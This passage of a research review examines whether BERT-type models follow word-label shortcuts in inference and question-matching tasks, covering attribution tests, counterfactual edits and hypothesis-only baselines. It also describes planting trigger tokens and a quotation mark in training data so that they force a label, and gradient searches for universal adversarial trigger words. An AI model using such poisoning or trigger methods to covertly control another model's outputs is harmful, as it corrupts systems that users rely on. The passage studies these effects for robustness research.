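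Another explanation is possible because Du and colleagues traced the prediction back only to BERT's output vectors, not to the input words. They attached a bidirectional LSTM (an older design that processes a sequence in both directions) to BERT and computed the scores only for the LSTM. Attention in BERT has already mixed information between the sentences, so the vector at the position of a hypothesis word may encode how that word compares with the premise. The method would then attribute the whole comparison to the hypothesis.

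In one example from Du and colleagues, the premise is "equivalent to increasing national saving to 19" and the hypothesis is "national savings are 18 now". The correct label is contradiction, but the model predicted entailment, which they blame on the model using 18 as a shortcut. A careful reader would also focus on 18, to compare it with 19.

### Testing the methods with planted words

Attribution methods often disagree. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) includes a film-review sentence in which the gradient norm scores "eastwood" highest of all the words, LIME and gradient times input score it lowest, and integrated gradients gives it a middling score. Someone who suspected that the model was using film stars' names could find evidence for or against this, depending on the method.

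To find out which methods to trust, they planted shortcuts in three sets of single texts: short film-review sentences, long film reviews, and online comments labelled as toxic or not. They enlarged each set by 20 per cent with copies of existing texts, into which they inserted made-up tokens that determined the label. In the simplest version, one token meant label 0 and another meant label 1. In a second version, a token determined the label only if another special token was present, and in a third, the order of two tokens determined the label.

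They then confirmed that the models used the planted tokens. On test texts where only these tokens predicted the label, models trained with them were right at least 99.7 per cent of the time, while models trained on the original data were right 50 per cent of the time. A good attribution method should therefore rank the planted tokens highest. Precision is the share of the top places that the planted tokens took, counting one place for the single-token version and two for the others. The table gives the range over the three datasets for BERT.

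| Method | Single token | Token that needs another | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| LIME, 1,000 altered copies | 0.97–0.99 | 0.58–0.87 | 0.70–0.77 |
| Integrated gradients, mask-token baseline | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |

The simplest method did best. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients scored exactly the same as gradient times input in all nine tests, so averaging gradients along the path gained nothing. Small implementation choices had large effects. Taking the mean of the gradient's entries instead of their L2 norm reduced single-token precision from 0.99 to between 0.39 and 0.44. LIME fell to 0.67 on the toxicity data with only 100 altered copies, and it generally worked better when it replaced words with the unknown-word token than when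 it masked or deleted them.

The ranking of methods also depends on the network. For an LSTM, the gradient norm found only 37 per cent of the single tokens in the toxicity data, while gradient times input found all of them.

This is moderately reassuring for the question-matching results. LIME can find single-word cues in BERT if it makes enough altered copies, and a pair of 11 words has only 2,047 subsets that leave at least one word visible, so 1,000 copies would cover a good part of them. But Yanrui Du and colleagues do not report how many copies they used or how they masked words. LIME was also noticeably worse at finding cues made of two tokens, and comparing two questions always involves at least two words.

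The NLI results are less well supported, since Mengnan Du and colleagues used a zero baseline. But the poor scores in the table do not apply directly to their work, because they used the L2 norm to combine the numbers for each word and analysed an LSTM on top of BERT. For plain LSTMs, integrated gradients with a zero baseline found 78 to 100 per cent of the single tokens. Nobody has tested the accuracy of their exact combination.

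Bastings and colleagues also tested only single texts, with one training run for each model. Their planted tokens were new to the model and predicted the label perfectly, whereas "handy" is an ordinary word that predicts the label correctly 94 per cent of the time and often appears in both questions. A planted-word test on question pairs would be more relevant and easy to set up.

### Deleting a word, or everything else

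A more direct measure, called occlusion, is to delete a word and see how much the prediction changes. The word's score is *f*(whole input) − *f*(input without the word). *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (Chen and Besenk, 2026) compared occlusion with integrated gradients and attention scores on film reviews, news and software bug reports. Deleting the word ranked highest by occlusion changed the predicted label more often than deleting the word ranked highest by either other method. This result follows partly from the method itself, because occlusion ranks words by how much the prediction changes when they are deleted.

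Deleting a word can change the correct label as well as the model's prediction. When Chen and Besenk deleted the top-ranked word from film-review sentences, the prediction of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, changed in 17.57 per cent of cases. They then used other language models to discard edits that altered the meaning or sounded unnatural, and the rate fell to 1.71 per cent. This filter was too strict, since across all their tasks people judged that 66 of 108 edits rejected by its meaning check had kept the correct label. Even so, plain deletion exaggerates how often a model fails.

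For sentence pairs, deletion also misses cues that occur twice. In the "handy torch" example, the occlusion score of either "handy" is zero.

Gardner and colleagues gave a fine-tuned model one word at a time, first as the premise with an empty hypothesis and then as the hypothesis with an empty premise, and averaged the two predictions. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the strongest statistical link to it against the 50 with the weakest.

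When ALBERT, a compact variant of BERT, was fine-tuned on SNLI, words strongly linked to a label raised that label's average probability by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. When RoBERTa was fine-tuned on RTE, an NLI dataset about a hundredth the size of SNLI, the increase for entailment was only 2.2 points. This fits the theory that larger datasets contain more detectable biases, although the models also differed.

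With only one word, there is nothing to compare, so these shifts must come from the word itself. Averaging over the premise and hypothesis positions may hide part of the effect, since words in SNLI's premises should have no skew. Real examples don't pair a one-word premise with an empty hypothesis, though, and Gardner and colleagues warn that a model may treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

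### Swapping a word and tracing the effect

Swapping a word for a neutral alternative keeps the sentence intact. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) did this with actors' names in film reviews. They put one actor's name only in positive training reviews and another's only in negative ones. The names appeared in 0.3 per cent of the training reviews, which were used to fine-tune GPT-2, a text-generating model from 2019. With the original names, the model classified 84 per cent of positive test reviews and 70 per cent of negative ones correctly. With names associated with the wrong label, these figures fell to 54 and 33 per cent.

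To find the parts of the network responsible, they then ran the model on a review with a neutral name, but replaced the output of selected parts with what those parts had produced for the "negative" actor. If the prediction shifts as though the actor were present, those parts help produce the effect. The main ones were the first layer's feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, and a few attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) near the end of the network. Transferring the signal along this route alone reproduced 11.0 points of the 19.5-point drop in accuracy that the actor's name caused on positive reviews.

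The heads responded to the name and pushed the prediction towards a label, largely regardless of the rest of the review. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than a high attribution score, because a word that mattered only through comparison with other words should not have such a fixed effect. The experiment used single reviews and a planted cue, so researchers would have to repeat it on question pairs to learn whether "handy" works the same way.

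### Removing a cue and keeping the label

Ravuru and Srivastava apply the idea of a label-preserving edit to natural cues in sentence pairs. Their UNMASK system starts with the ten cues in MNLI that a language model proposed and label counts confirmed. For each cue, it first takes the pairs that contain the cue but have a different correct label, and checks whether the classifier predicts the cue's label more often on these than on pairs without the cue. All ten cues passed this check for both BERT and RoBERTa.

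That could still be due to something else the pairs have in common, so the next step is an intervention. GPT-4o rewrites a pair to remove the cue while keeping the relation between the sentences. A line of code confirms that the cue is gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, judges whether the label still holds. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. The effect is

Δ*p* = *p*(cue's label, edited pair) − *p*(cue's label, original pair).

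A cue passes if the average Δ*p* is below −3 percentage points and a paired *t*-test is significant at the 1 per cent level. Removing negation from the hypothesis lowered BERT's probability of contradiction by 7.9 points on average. Nine of the ten cues passed on BERT and six on RoBERTa, and the results were the same in all three training runs of each model. The table shows six of the ten cues.

| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Δ*p* for BERT, in points | Passes on |
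|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | both |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| Absolute words of opposite meaning, such as "all" and "nothing" | contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
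| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | neither |

The last cue has the highest odds ratio of the ten but failed the test on both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that a strong correlation in the data need not affect the model. The principle is right, but the result is inconclusive and so is poor evidence for it. The cue affected BERT about as much as negation did, and the test had only 27 pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that it had a 34 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. Raising that to 80 per cent would take about 80 pairs, even at the more lenient 5 per cent level.

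The cues that passed also need some caution. A human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted NLI edits and found that 45 had clearly kept the label. The other five were borderline, such as a change from "never" to "rarely", which can turn a contradiction into a neutral pair. If a tenth of the edits changed the label, a perfect model could lower its probability of contradiction from 1 to 0 on those edits. The average would then fall by 10 points without any shortcut, which is more than the whole effect of negation.

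Changed labels can't explain all the results. For the cue that combines "there" or "is" with "no", BERT's probability fell by 6.8 points, while RoBERTa's hardly moved on the same edited pairs. If the edits had changed the labels, RoBERTa's probability should have changed too, since RoBERTa is the more accurate model. The difference between the models is therefore better evidence of a shortcut in BERT than the size of any single drop.

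Because the edited pairs came from the training set, the model may have been unusually confident about them, and any rewording could have reduced that confidence. The results for film reviews suggest that this effect is small, at least for single texts. Ravuru and Srivastava tested 13 groups of words such as "excellent" and "terrible" in two datasets, and none passed. The average change was 0.3 points in one dataset and 0.7 in the other.

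The test shows that the prediction does not depend on the particular word "terrible" when the meaning stays the same. BERT may still use the word when it is present, but an edit that keeps a review negative has to leave or supply other negative wording, and the model can reach the same answer from that. This makes the test useful for finding shortcuts, because it separates "terrible" from a word like "handy".

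When a pair contains several of the cues, UNMASK has GPT-4o try to remove them all together, then attributes the full change in the prediction to each cue that disappears. The figures are therefore upper limits for individual cues. In online comments, removing interjections along with other cues lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 24 points, but interjections did not pass when they were the only cue removed.

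Replacing "handy" with "quick" in both questions would test the effect of removing "handy". Most biased words in LCQMC are too rare to test separately, so one would have to pool the results for many words. Making the same number of replacements for equally rare but unbiased words would show how much rewording alone changes the predictions. Using pairs from outside the training set would avoid testing the model on examples it has already seen.

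## Do the models follow the word's label instead of comparing the sentences?

Partial-input baselines measure how accurately a classifier can label pairs using only the cues in one sentence. For NLI, researchers usually remove the premise. When Gururangan and colleagues did this, their simple classifier correctly labelled two thirds of SNLI's test pairs and more than half of MNLI's. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still uses this check, with a hypothesis-only model built from ELECTRA, a pretrained encoder with BERT's architecture but a different pretraining method.

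These scores describe the datasets. They don't measure whether a model that receives both sentences also relies on the hypothesis alone, although researchers have often treated the two questions as one.

### What one sentence gives away

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural network on the hypotheses of ten datasets. The table lists the datasets by size, and its MNLI scores are for the MNLI development set.

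| Dataset | Examples | Source of the hypotheses | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 550,000 | crowdworkers | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MNLI | 425,000 | crowdworkers | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | 150,000 | templates about participants in events | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| FN+ | 150,000 | premises with one word replaced | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| JOCI | 30,000 | automatic generation | 62.6% | 57.3% |
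| SciTail | 25,000 | school science questions | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| SICK | 10,000 | rules applied to existing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | 10,000 | simplified photo captions | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| ADD-1 | 5,000 | premises with an adjective added or removed | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| DPR | 3,400 | premises with a pronoun replaced | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The hypothesis helped the network most on datasets where crowdworkers were asked to write it. But the four datasets where it did not help at all are the four smallest, so the network may have had too few examples to learn from. In one of these, DPR, the premise "People raise dogs because they are obedient" is paired with the hypothesis "People raise dogs because dogs are obedient". The hypothesis repeats the whole premise, so a person could answer from it alone, yet the network did no better than guessing.

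A high score can also come from knowledge about the world rather than a lexical shortcut. On SPR, the hypothesis-only network beat the 80.6 per cent scored by the best published system that used both sentences. One SPR hypothesis is "The judge was aware of the dismissing". Judges are usually aware of what they dismiss, so such knowledge may account for some of the network's accuracy.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, warn that a high score on partial input shows that a model can cheat on a dataset, but a low score does not rule out cheating. For example, a model that sees only one sentence can't detect a cue that depends on both, such as "always" in the premise with "never" in the hypothesis. Even for cues in the hypothesis alone, a model's hypothesis-only accuracy should be compared with the accuracy of always guessing the most common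 label. *A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference* (2025) instead compares it with accuracy on both sentences, and concludes from the large drop that its dataset has no hypothesis-only artifacts. SNLI also shows a large drop, although it has many such artifacts.

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) repeated the SNLI experiment with ELECTRA-Small. The model scored 61.6 per cent when given only the hypothesis and 89.4 per cent when given both sentences. Román Jaimes writes that NLI models often bypass reasoning about how the sentences relate, and that a score between 33.3 and 61.6 per cent probably reflects spurious correlations.

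The two scores support a weaker conclusion. On at least 27.8 per cent of all test pairs (89.4 − 61.6), the full model was right and the hypothesis-only model was wrong, so the full model probably used the premise on those pairs. Both models were right on between 51.0 and 61.6 per cent of all pairs, and the full model could have answered those with or without using the premise.

Some of the 61.6 per cent also comes from lucky guesses. Suppose the hypothesis reveals the label in a share *k* of the pairs and gives no information about it in the rest, where the model guesses at random among three labels. Then *k* + (1 − *k*)/3 = 0.616, so *k* is about 0.42.

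In question matching, models can also partly predict the label from just one of the two questions. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, trained 12 models on single questions from the Quora dataset. The models scored between 74.3 and 78.8 per cent, compared with 63.2 per cent for always answering "no match". This fits the selection patterns Zhang and colleagues found in the same data.

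### Changing the premise and keeping the hypothesis

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, object to inferring how models behave from what datasets contain. They compare training a model on partial inputs to teaching a person a task with half of every example missing. The person would have to learn the giveaways, but might well learn the task properly if shown the full examples.

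To test this, they fine-tuned one RoBERTa model on only the hypotheses in SNLI, which scored 70 per cent, and another on the full pairs, which scored 91 per cent. They also trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words and short phrases in both sentences but ignores how the sentences relate. They then picked test pairs that the hypothesis-only RoBERTa or the bag-of-words classifier had labelled correctly, because these were the most likely to contain cues. One researcher rewrote each premise by hand so that the correct label changed, and the other checked the result without seeing the labels.

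In one pair's premise, a little girl walks an ox through a lush green field, and the hypothesis is "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". In the rewritten premise, she sits on the ox in the middle of the Sahara, which changes the label from contradiction to entailment. A model that used only the hypothesis would give the same answer to both versions, so it would fail on every rewritten pair whose original it had labelled correctly.

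The table gives the accuracy of the full RoBERTa model on 300 rewritten pairs, 50 in each row.

| Original label | New label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | entailment | 90% |
| Contradiction | neutral | 78% |
| Neutral | contradiction | 78% |
| Entailment | neutral | 76% |
| Entailment | contradiction | 76% |
| Neutral | entailment | 42% |

The average is 73 per cent, so the model plainly uses the premise. Accuracy was about 75 per cent on another 300 examples, from a task in which an extra sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. The bag-of-words classifier got only 16 per cent of the rewritten SNLI pairs right, partly because many pairs were selected for the test after this classifier had got the original version right. Its failure still shows that adding up separate words is not enough to pass. It doesn't rule out word overlap as an explanation for the model's accuracy,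 because a classifier of this kind can't detect that a word occurs in both sentences.

Srikanth and Rudinger describe the accuracy as consistently above 70 per cent, but in the last row the model was right on only 21 of 50 pairs. SNLI's neutral hypotheses tend to contain added details and purposes, and the model apparently kept answering "neutral" even when the new premise supplied the missing detail. It correctly predicted entailment for 90 per cent of the former contradictions, so entailment itself was not the difficulty. But neutral hypotheses contain more claims that a premise has to support, so some of these pairs may have been hard for other reasons.

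*Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) tested RoBERTa on SNLI hypotheses paired with uninformative premises. Accuracy was 23.3 points higher on the hypotheses that a hypothesis-only classifier can solve than on the rest, where RoBERTa did worse than guessing. So the model had learned the cues in the hypotheses and used them when the premise didn't help.

### Swapping in an unrelated sentence

Rewriting premises by hand is slow, so Elazar and colleagues automated the idea by replacing one sentence of a pair with the corresponding sentence from another, randomly chosen pair. Two unrelated sentences should get the label "neutral" in NLI and "no match" in question matching. They therefore tested only pairs that the model had first given some other label, and measured how often its answer changed. They made five random replacements for each pair.

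The method depends on random sentences being unrelated. In a check of 50 altered pairs per dataset, this held for every pair from MNLI and Quora but for only 70 per cent of those from SNLI, so SNLI was left out. SNLI's captions mostly describe people doing things, and its annotators assumed that both sentences described the same scene. A sentence about a man pointing at a chalkboard therefore contradicts one about a person with a big bag walking over rough ground.

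On MNLI, the 12 fine-tuned models changed their answers in 46.9 to 81.8 per cent of cases. The smaller BERT did so in 74.6 per cent and the smaller RoBERTa in 73.4 per cent, so in about a quarter of cases these two models still answered "entailment" or "contradiction" when the premise had nothing to do with the hypothesis. The larger BERT and RoBERTa did worse, at 64.3 and 69.8 per cent, although they were more accurate on ordinary pairs.

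Examples in a prompt could produce a similar effect without any fine-tuning. When Elazar and colleagues gave GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, nine MNLI examples instead of none, its accuracy rose from 53.7 to 77.4 per cent, but the share of its answers that changed with the premise fell from 92.9 to 62.0 per cent. They suspect that MNLI was in the model's training data and that it had partly memorised the labels. Without examples, Flan-T5-XL, a model trained on many tasks with written instructions, changed 98.9 per cent of its answers when the premise changed and was 89.5 per cent accurate.

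Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that models do not ignore the premise, while Elazar and colleagues conclude that models trained on MNLI are inattentive to it. But the smaller RoBERTa scored 73 per cent in both studies, so they disagree mostly about how to describe a model that uses the premise about three times out of four. The studies also used different datasets, and one measure requires the correct new label while the other requires only that the label change.

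Eleven of the 12 question-matching models trained on Quora changed 99.9 per cent of their "match" answers when an unrelated question replaced one of the two, and the other model changed 97.1 per cent. A single question contains a good deal of information about Quora's label for the pair, but it was almost never enough to make a model that saw both questions answer "match".

This is good evidence against a crude rule such as "answer 1 whenever 'handy' appears", but it has three gaps. Elazar and colleagues point out that a model relying on word overlap would pass the test, because random questions share few words. The test also leaves out pairs that the model labels "no match", so it doesn't measure the effect of words biased towards label 0. Finally, an average over a whole dataset can hide a strong effect of rare words such as "handy", which occurs in only 0.015 per cent of the training pairs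 in LCQMC.

### Counting predictions when a biased word ranks first

Yanrui Du and colleagues looked at biased words directly. They had used LIME to rank the words in each test pair by contribution to the prediction. They now compared all pairs containing a biased word with the pairs in which that word ranked first. For each group and label *c*, they computed a tendency ratio:

*T*(*c*) = number of pairs the model labels *c* / number of pairs whose correct label is *c*.

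If 100 pairs have label 0 and the model answers 0 for 110 pairs, *T*(0) is 1.10. If models follow biased words, the ratio for a word's label should be higher where that word ranks first. The table shows this difference for fine-tuned BERT, ERNIE and RoBERTa.

| Test set | Words biased towards 0: change in *T*(0) | Words biased towards 1: change in *T*(1) |
|---|---|---|
| LCQMC | a rise | almost none |
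| DuQM | +0.07 on average | +0.06 on average |
| OPPO | −0.02 to −0.05 | +0.26 on average |

Du and colleagues conclude that models rely too much on biased words when assigning labels, but there are several reasons to doubt that the ratio can show this.

It is not an error rate. A pair can enter the count of predictions by mistake (a false 0) or drop out of it by mistake (a missed 0), and these errors cancel:

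*T*(0) = 1 + (false 0s − missed 0s) / (pairs whose correct label is 0).

A model that got every pair wrong in a set with equal numbers of both labels would have a ratio of 1. The ratio can rise because the model predicts more false 0s, as the shortcut explanation requires, or because it misses fewer true 0s, which is an improvement.

The ratio also depends on how common each label is in the group. Suppose a model wrongly labels 20 per cent of non-matching pairs as 1, and its error rates stay the same. If the share of matching pairs fell from 28.4 per cent, the figure for OPPO as a whole, to 20.7 per cent, *T*(1) would rise by 0.26. Du and colleagues give the size of each group but not its mix of labels, so readers cannot correct for this.

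Some of the groups are also small. For BERT on OPPO, a word biased towards label 1 ranked first in only 159 pairs. If matching pairs are as common in this group as in the rest of OPPO, about 45 of them match, and a rise of 0.26 amounts to about 12 predictions. On the same assumption, the rise for label 1 on DuQM is about 6 predictions and the rise for label 0 about 42. So the rise for label 0 on DuQM, though smaller as a percentage, is better supported than the one on OPPO.

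A word that counts as evidence for label 0 is more likely to be the top contributor when the model answers 0 than when it answers 1. Grouping pairs by whether that word ranks first therefore also tends to select pairs where the model answered 0.

In a hypothetical example, a model labels 1,000 pairs containing words biased towards label 0 and makes mistakes on 20 per cent of the pairs with each label. The biased word ranks first in 40 per cent of the pairs the model labels 0 and in 10 per cent of those it labels 1.

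| | All pairs | Pairs where the word ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 1,000 | 286 |
| Correct label is 0 | 700 | 238 |
| Model answers 0 | 620 | 248 |
| *T*(0) | 0.89 | 1.04 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 87% |

The ratio rises by 0.16, twice as much as on DuQM, and the model is more accurate in the selected group. The same would happen with a word that isn't a shortcut, such as "noodles", which determines the correct answer in the egg-frying example.

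How much this affected the real figures depends on how Du and colleagues ranked words that counted against the prediction, which they do not explain. Selection alone would tend to produce a rise in every cell of the results, and so would a simple tendency to follow the word's label. Two of the six cells show no rise, so neither can fully explain the results.

### Where word overlap interferes

Du and colleagues attribute the missing rise in *T*(0) on OPPO to word overlap, because models also tend to answer 0 when two questions share few words. If many of the pairs have low overlap, the models already tend to answer 0, and a biased word can add little to that tendency.

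To reduce this influence, they kept only pairs with a small edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one question into the other. At distance 1, the two questions are nearly identical, so overlap favours label 1 and any tendency towards 0 must come from something else. Each row of the table includes the pairs in the rows above it. For each model, the first number is *T*(0) for all pairs with a word biased towards 0, and the second is *T*(0) for only the pairs where that word ranks first.

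| Edit distance | BERT | ERNIE | RoBERTa | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 0.739 / 0.833 | 0.761 / 0.857 | 0.870 / 0.938 | 0.086 |
| 2 or less | 0.765 / 0.821 | 0.779 / 0.786 | 0.875 / 0.932 | 0.040 |
| 3 or less | 0.800 / 0.847 | 0.841 / 0.847 | 0.905 / 0.935 | 0.028 |
| 4 or less | 0.866 / 0.909 | 0.894 / 0.905 | 0.950 / 0.978 | 0.027 |
| 5 or less | 0.910 / 0.933 | 0.946 / 0.970 | 0.984 / 1.004 | 0.022 |

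The gap is largest where overlap is highest, as Du and colleagues expected. It is positive for every model at every distance, so it is reasonable to think the two cues interact.

All but one of the ratios are below 1, which means that the models answered 0 too rarely, whether or not a biased word ranked first. At distance 1, BERT gave 74 answers of 0 for every 100 pairs whose correct answer was 0. Where the biased word ranked first, it gave 83. The word moved the total closer to the correct number, as we would expect if many of these words were the only difference between the two questions.

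Overlap also seems to matter more than the biased words. As the limit on edit distance rises from 1 to 5, *T*(0) increases by 0.17 for BERT and 0.19 for ERNIE, about twice the largest gap for the biased words. Each row includes the pairs from earlier rows, so the real difference between near-identical and less similar pairs is larger. The comparison is rough because the mix of labels probably changes with distance too.

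A more direct test would compare how often models answer 0 on matching pairs that contain a word biased towards 0 and on matching pairs with the same overlap and an equally rare, unbiased word. All the pairs would then have the same correct label, and they wouldn't need to be selected by attribution.

### Adding one word to every hypothesis

If adding a single word can change a model's answer on almost any sentence pair, the model cannot be giving much weight to comparing the sentences in those pairs. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues searched for words that had this effect when added to the start of SNLI hypotheses.

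Their search starts with a neutral word such as "the" in front of every hypothesis and a target label that is wrong for these pairs. It computes the gradient of the loss for the target label with respect to the added word's vector *e*, averaged over a batch of pairs. It then looks for the vocabulary word whose vector *e*′ makes

(*e*′ − *e*) · gradient

as low as possible. This estimates which replacement would most increase the probability of the wrong label. The program makes the replacement and repeats the process, keeping several good candidates at each step.

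They ran the search on ESIM and a decomposable attention model, two networks that predate BERT and are designed to align the words of the two sentences. They then tried the words on a third network not used in the search, a version of the attention model with pretrained word vectors from ELMo.

| Correct label | Added word | ESIM | Attention model | Attention model with ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
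| Entailment | none | 89.5% | 89.5% | 90.9% |
| Entailment | nobody | 0.03% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Entailment | championship | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Neutral | none | 84.6% | 79.7% | 83.0% |
| Neutral | sleeping | 6.1% | 15.8% | 28.9% |
| Contradiction | none | 86.3% | 84.8% | 85.2% |
| Contradiction | joyously | 73.3% | 70.9% | 60.7% |

The attention model labelled 99.4 per cent of the entailment pairs as contradictions when "nobody" was put in front. This matches the training data, SNLI, where Román Jaimes counted 1,784 occurrences of "nobody is", all labelled contradiction.

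But the extra word may change the correct answer. A reader who had to interpret the ungrammatical sentence "Nobody a woman makes a purchase from a vendor outside" might well take it as a denial. If "championship" adds a claim that the premise does not support, the pair is arguably no longer an entailment.

Verma and Agarwal (2024), in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, found trigger words with ESIM and tested them on ELECTRA-Small. As a control, they repeated the test with random words, such as "diners" and "hands", that were spread more evenly over the labels.

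| Correct label | No added word | Random word | Trigger word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 90.2% | 71.2% | 25.8% |
| Neutral | 86.7% | 84.0% | 25.8% |
| Contradiction | 91.1% | 91.6% | 83.6% |

Random words accounted for 19 of the 64 points that entailment pairs lost, which fits the idea that any unsupported addition weakens an entailment. They accounted for almost none of the 61 points that neutral pairs lost. The triggers for neutral pairs included "cats", and 96 per cent of that word's occurrences in SNLI are in pairs labelled contradiction. With a trigger in front, the model labelled 74 per cent of the neutral pairs as contradictions. One of these paired "cats a funny human kicking" with a sentence about a youth kicking a soccer ball. Because "cats" is not a negation, its effect is better evidence of a shortcut than the effect of "nobody".

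Accuracy on contradictions fell much less in both studies, by 8 to 19 points on average for the three older networks and by 7 for ELECTRA-Small. Verma and Agarwal attribute this to strong cues that these hypotheses usually contain, which outweigh the added word. But a contradiction stays a contradiction when "joyously" comes before it, so a model that compared the sentences would also keep its answer. "Joyously" always has the label neutral in the training data, yet most predictions did not change when it was added, so a word's perfect association with a label is evidently not enough to determine the model's answer.

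ELECTRA-Small also kept about a quarter of its correct answers on entailment pairs, whereas the older networks kept almost none. The word lists differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a single word is less likely to change a pretrained encoder's answer.

### A quotation mark that decides the label

Mengnan Du and colleagues used a cue with no meaning. They took 10 per cent of MNLI's entailment examples, roughly 13,000 pairs, and started each hypothesis with a form of quotation mark that was rare in the original data. They then trained DistilBERT on the whole set.

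The test added the quotation mark to every hypothesis in a set of harder MNLI pairs. The model answered "entailment" every time, so it was right on all of the entailment pairs and none of the others. The correct labels stayed the same, since a quotation mark can't change whether one sentence follows from another.

On ordinary MNLI pairs without the mark, the same model scored 82.0 per cent, compared with 82.4 per cent for a model trained on the original data. A model can therefore learn to do the task about as well as before and also learn a cue that overrides everything else when it appears. Mengnan Du and colleagues take the experiment as confirmation that models rely exclusively on simple cues and ignore complex ones, but the score on unmarked pairs contradicts that as a general statement.

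The mark was a much stronger cue than most real words. It occurred in thousands of examples with practically no exceptions, while "handy" occurs in 35 with two exceptions. The result shows the effect a perfect and frequent cue can have, and "nobody" in SNLI is close to being such a cue.

### Is "bypassing" the right description?

These results are easier to reconcile if the word and the comparison both contribute to the answer. Suppose a model treats them as independent pieces of evidence. Then

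odds of a match = odds given the word × strength of the evidence from the comparison.

For "handy", the odds of "match" given the word are 33 to 2, or 16.5 to 1. The model still answers "match" if the comparison favours "no match" by 10 to 1, but answers "no match" if the comparison favours it by 20 to 1. A word with a biased degree of 0.8 gives odds of only 4 to 1, so weaker evidence would outweigh it. A mark that never appears with another label gives odds with no upper limit, so no comparison can outweigh it.

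The idea that the networks multiply odds in this way fits most of the findings, though no experiment has established it and the evidence from a word and from a comparison is not really independent. Models rely on the hypothesis when the premise is uninformative and usually change their answer when the premise clearly supports another label, but they still follow a cue that has almost no exceptions. Multiplying odds would also be the best strategy on test data with the same word counts as the training data, which is one reason fine-tuning produces it.

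"Bypassing" would mean that the comparison had no influence. Srikanth and Rudinger checked this on their 300 examples with an extra sentence by measuring the model's confidence in the original label before and after the edit. Confidence fell for most examples, so the model had taken the change into account, but it stayed high for a small cluster, although the label was now wrong. "Bypassing" fits that cluster and DistilBERT's answers on pairs with the planted mark, but it is too strong for how BERT-type models handle NLI in general. On MNLI, BERT, RoBERTa and the similar DeBERTa kept between a fifth and a little over a third of their entailment and contradiction answers when given an unrelated premise.

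The evidence that models skip the comparison is weaker for question matching. The models trained on Quora almost never called unrelated questions a match, and the tendency ratios on DuQM and OPPO are consistent with models that use biased words properly. A word like "handy" may still change the prediction in close cases. Testing that on LCQMC would require pairs of unrelated questions that share a biased word, such as one question about peeling garlic and one about a torch, and a second set of pairs in which an equally rare but unbiased word replaces it.

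## How reliable are the predictions when the words no longer match the labels?

BERT correctly labels 87 per cent of the question pairs in LCQMC's own test set. A lexical shortcut could contribute to that score, so researchers have tested fine-tuned models on other pairs, where a cue is less reliable or favours the wrong label. The table gives results for BERT after ordinary fine-tuning, and the last column gives the score of a strategy that never compares the two sentences. Yanrui Du and colleagues ran the LCQMC experiments, and Mengnan Du and colleagues ran the others.

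| Trained on | Changed test | Ordinary test | Changed test score | Without comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCQMC | DuQM | 87.16% | 67.99% | 72.3% (always "no match") |
| LCQMC | OPPO | 87.16% | 81.99% | 71.6% (always "no match") |
| FEVER | symmetric set | 85.10% | 54.01% | 50% (claim only) |
| MNLI | hard subset | 84.20% | 75.38% | 0% (the classifier that selected the pairs) |
| MNLI | HANS | 84.20% | 52.17% | 50% (always "entailment") |

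The drops range from 5 to 32 points. Each test changes something besides the biased words, so none of the drops measures the effect of those words alone.

### Question matching on DuQM and OPPO

ERNIE's accuracy falls from 87.63 per cent on LCQMC to 70.08 on DuQM, and the larger RoBERTa's falls from 87.58 to 72.86. A program that always answered 0 (no match) would score 72.3 per cent on DuQM, the share of its pairs that do not match. BERT and ERNIE score lower than that, and the larger RoBERTa scores about half a point higher.

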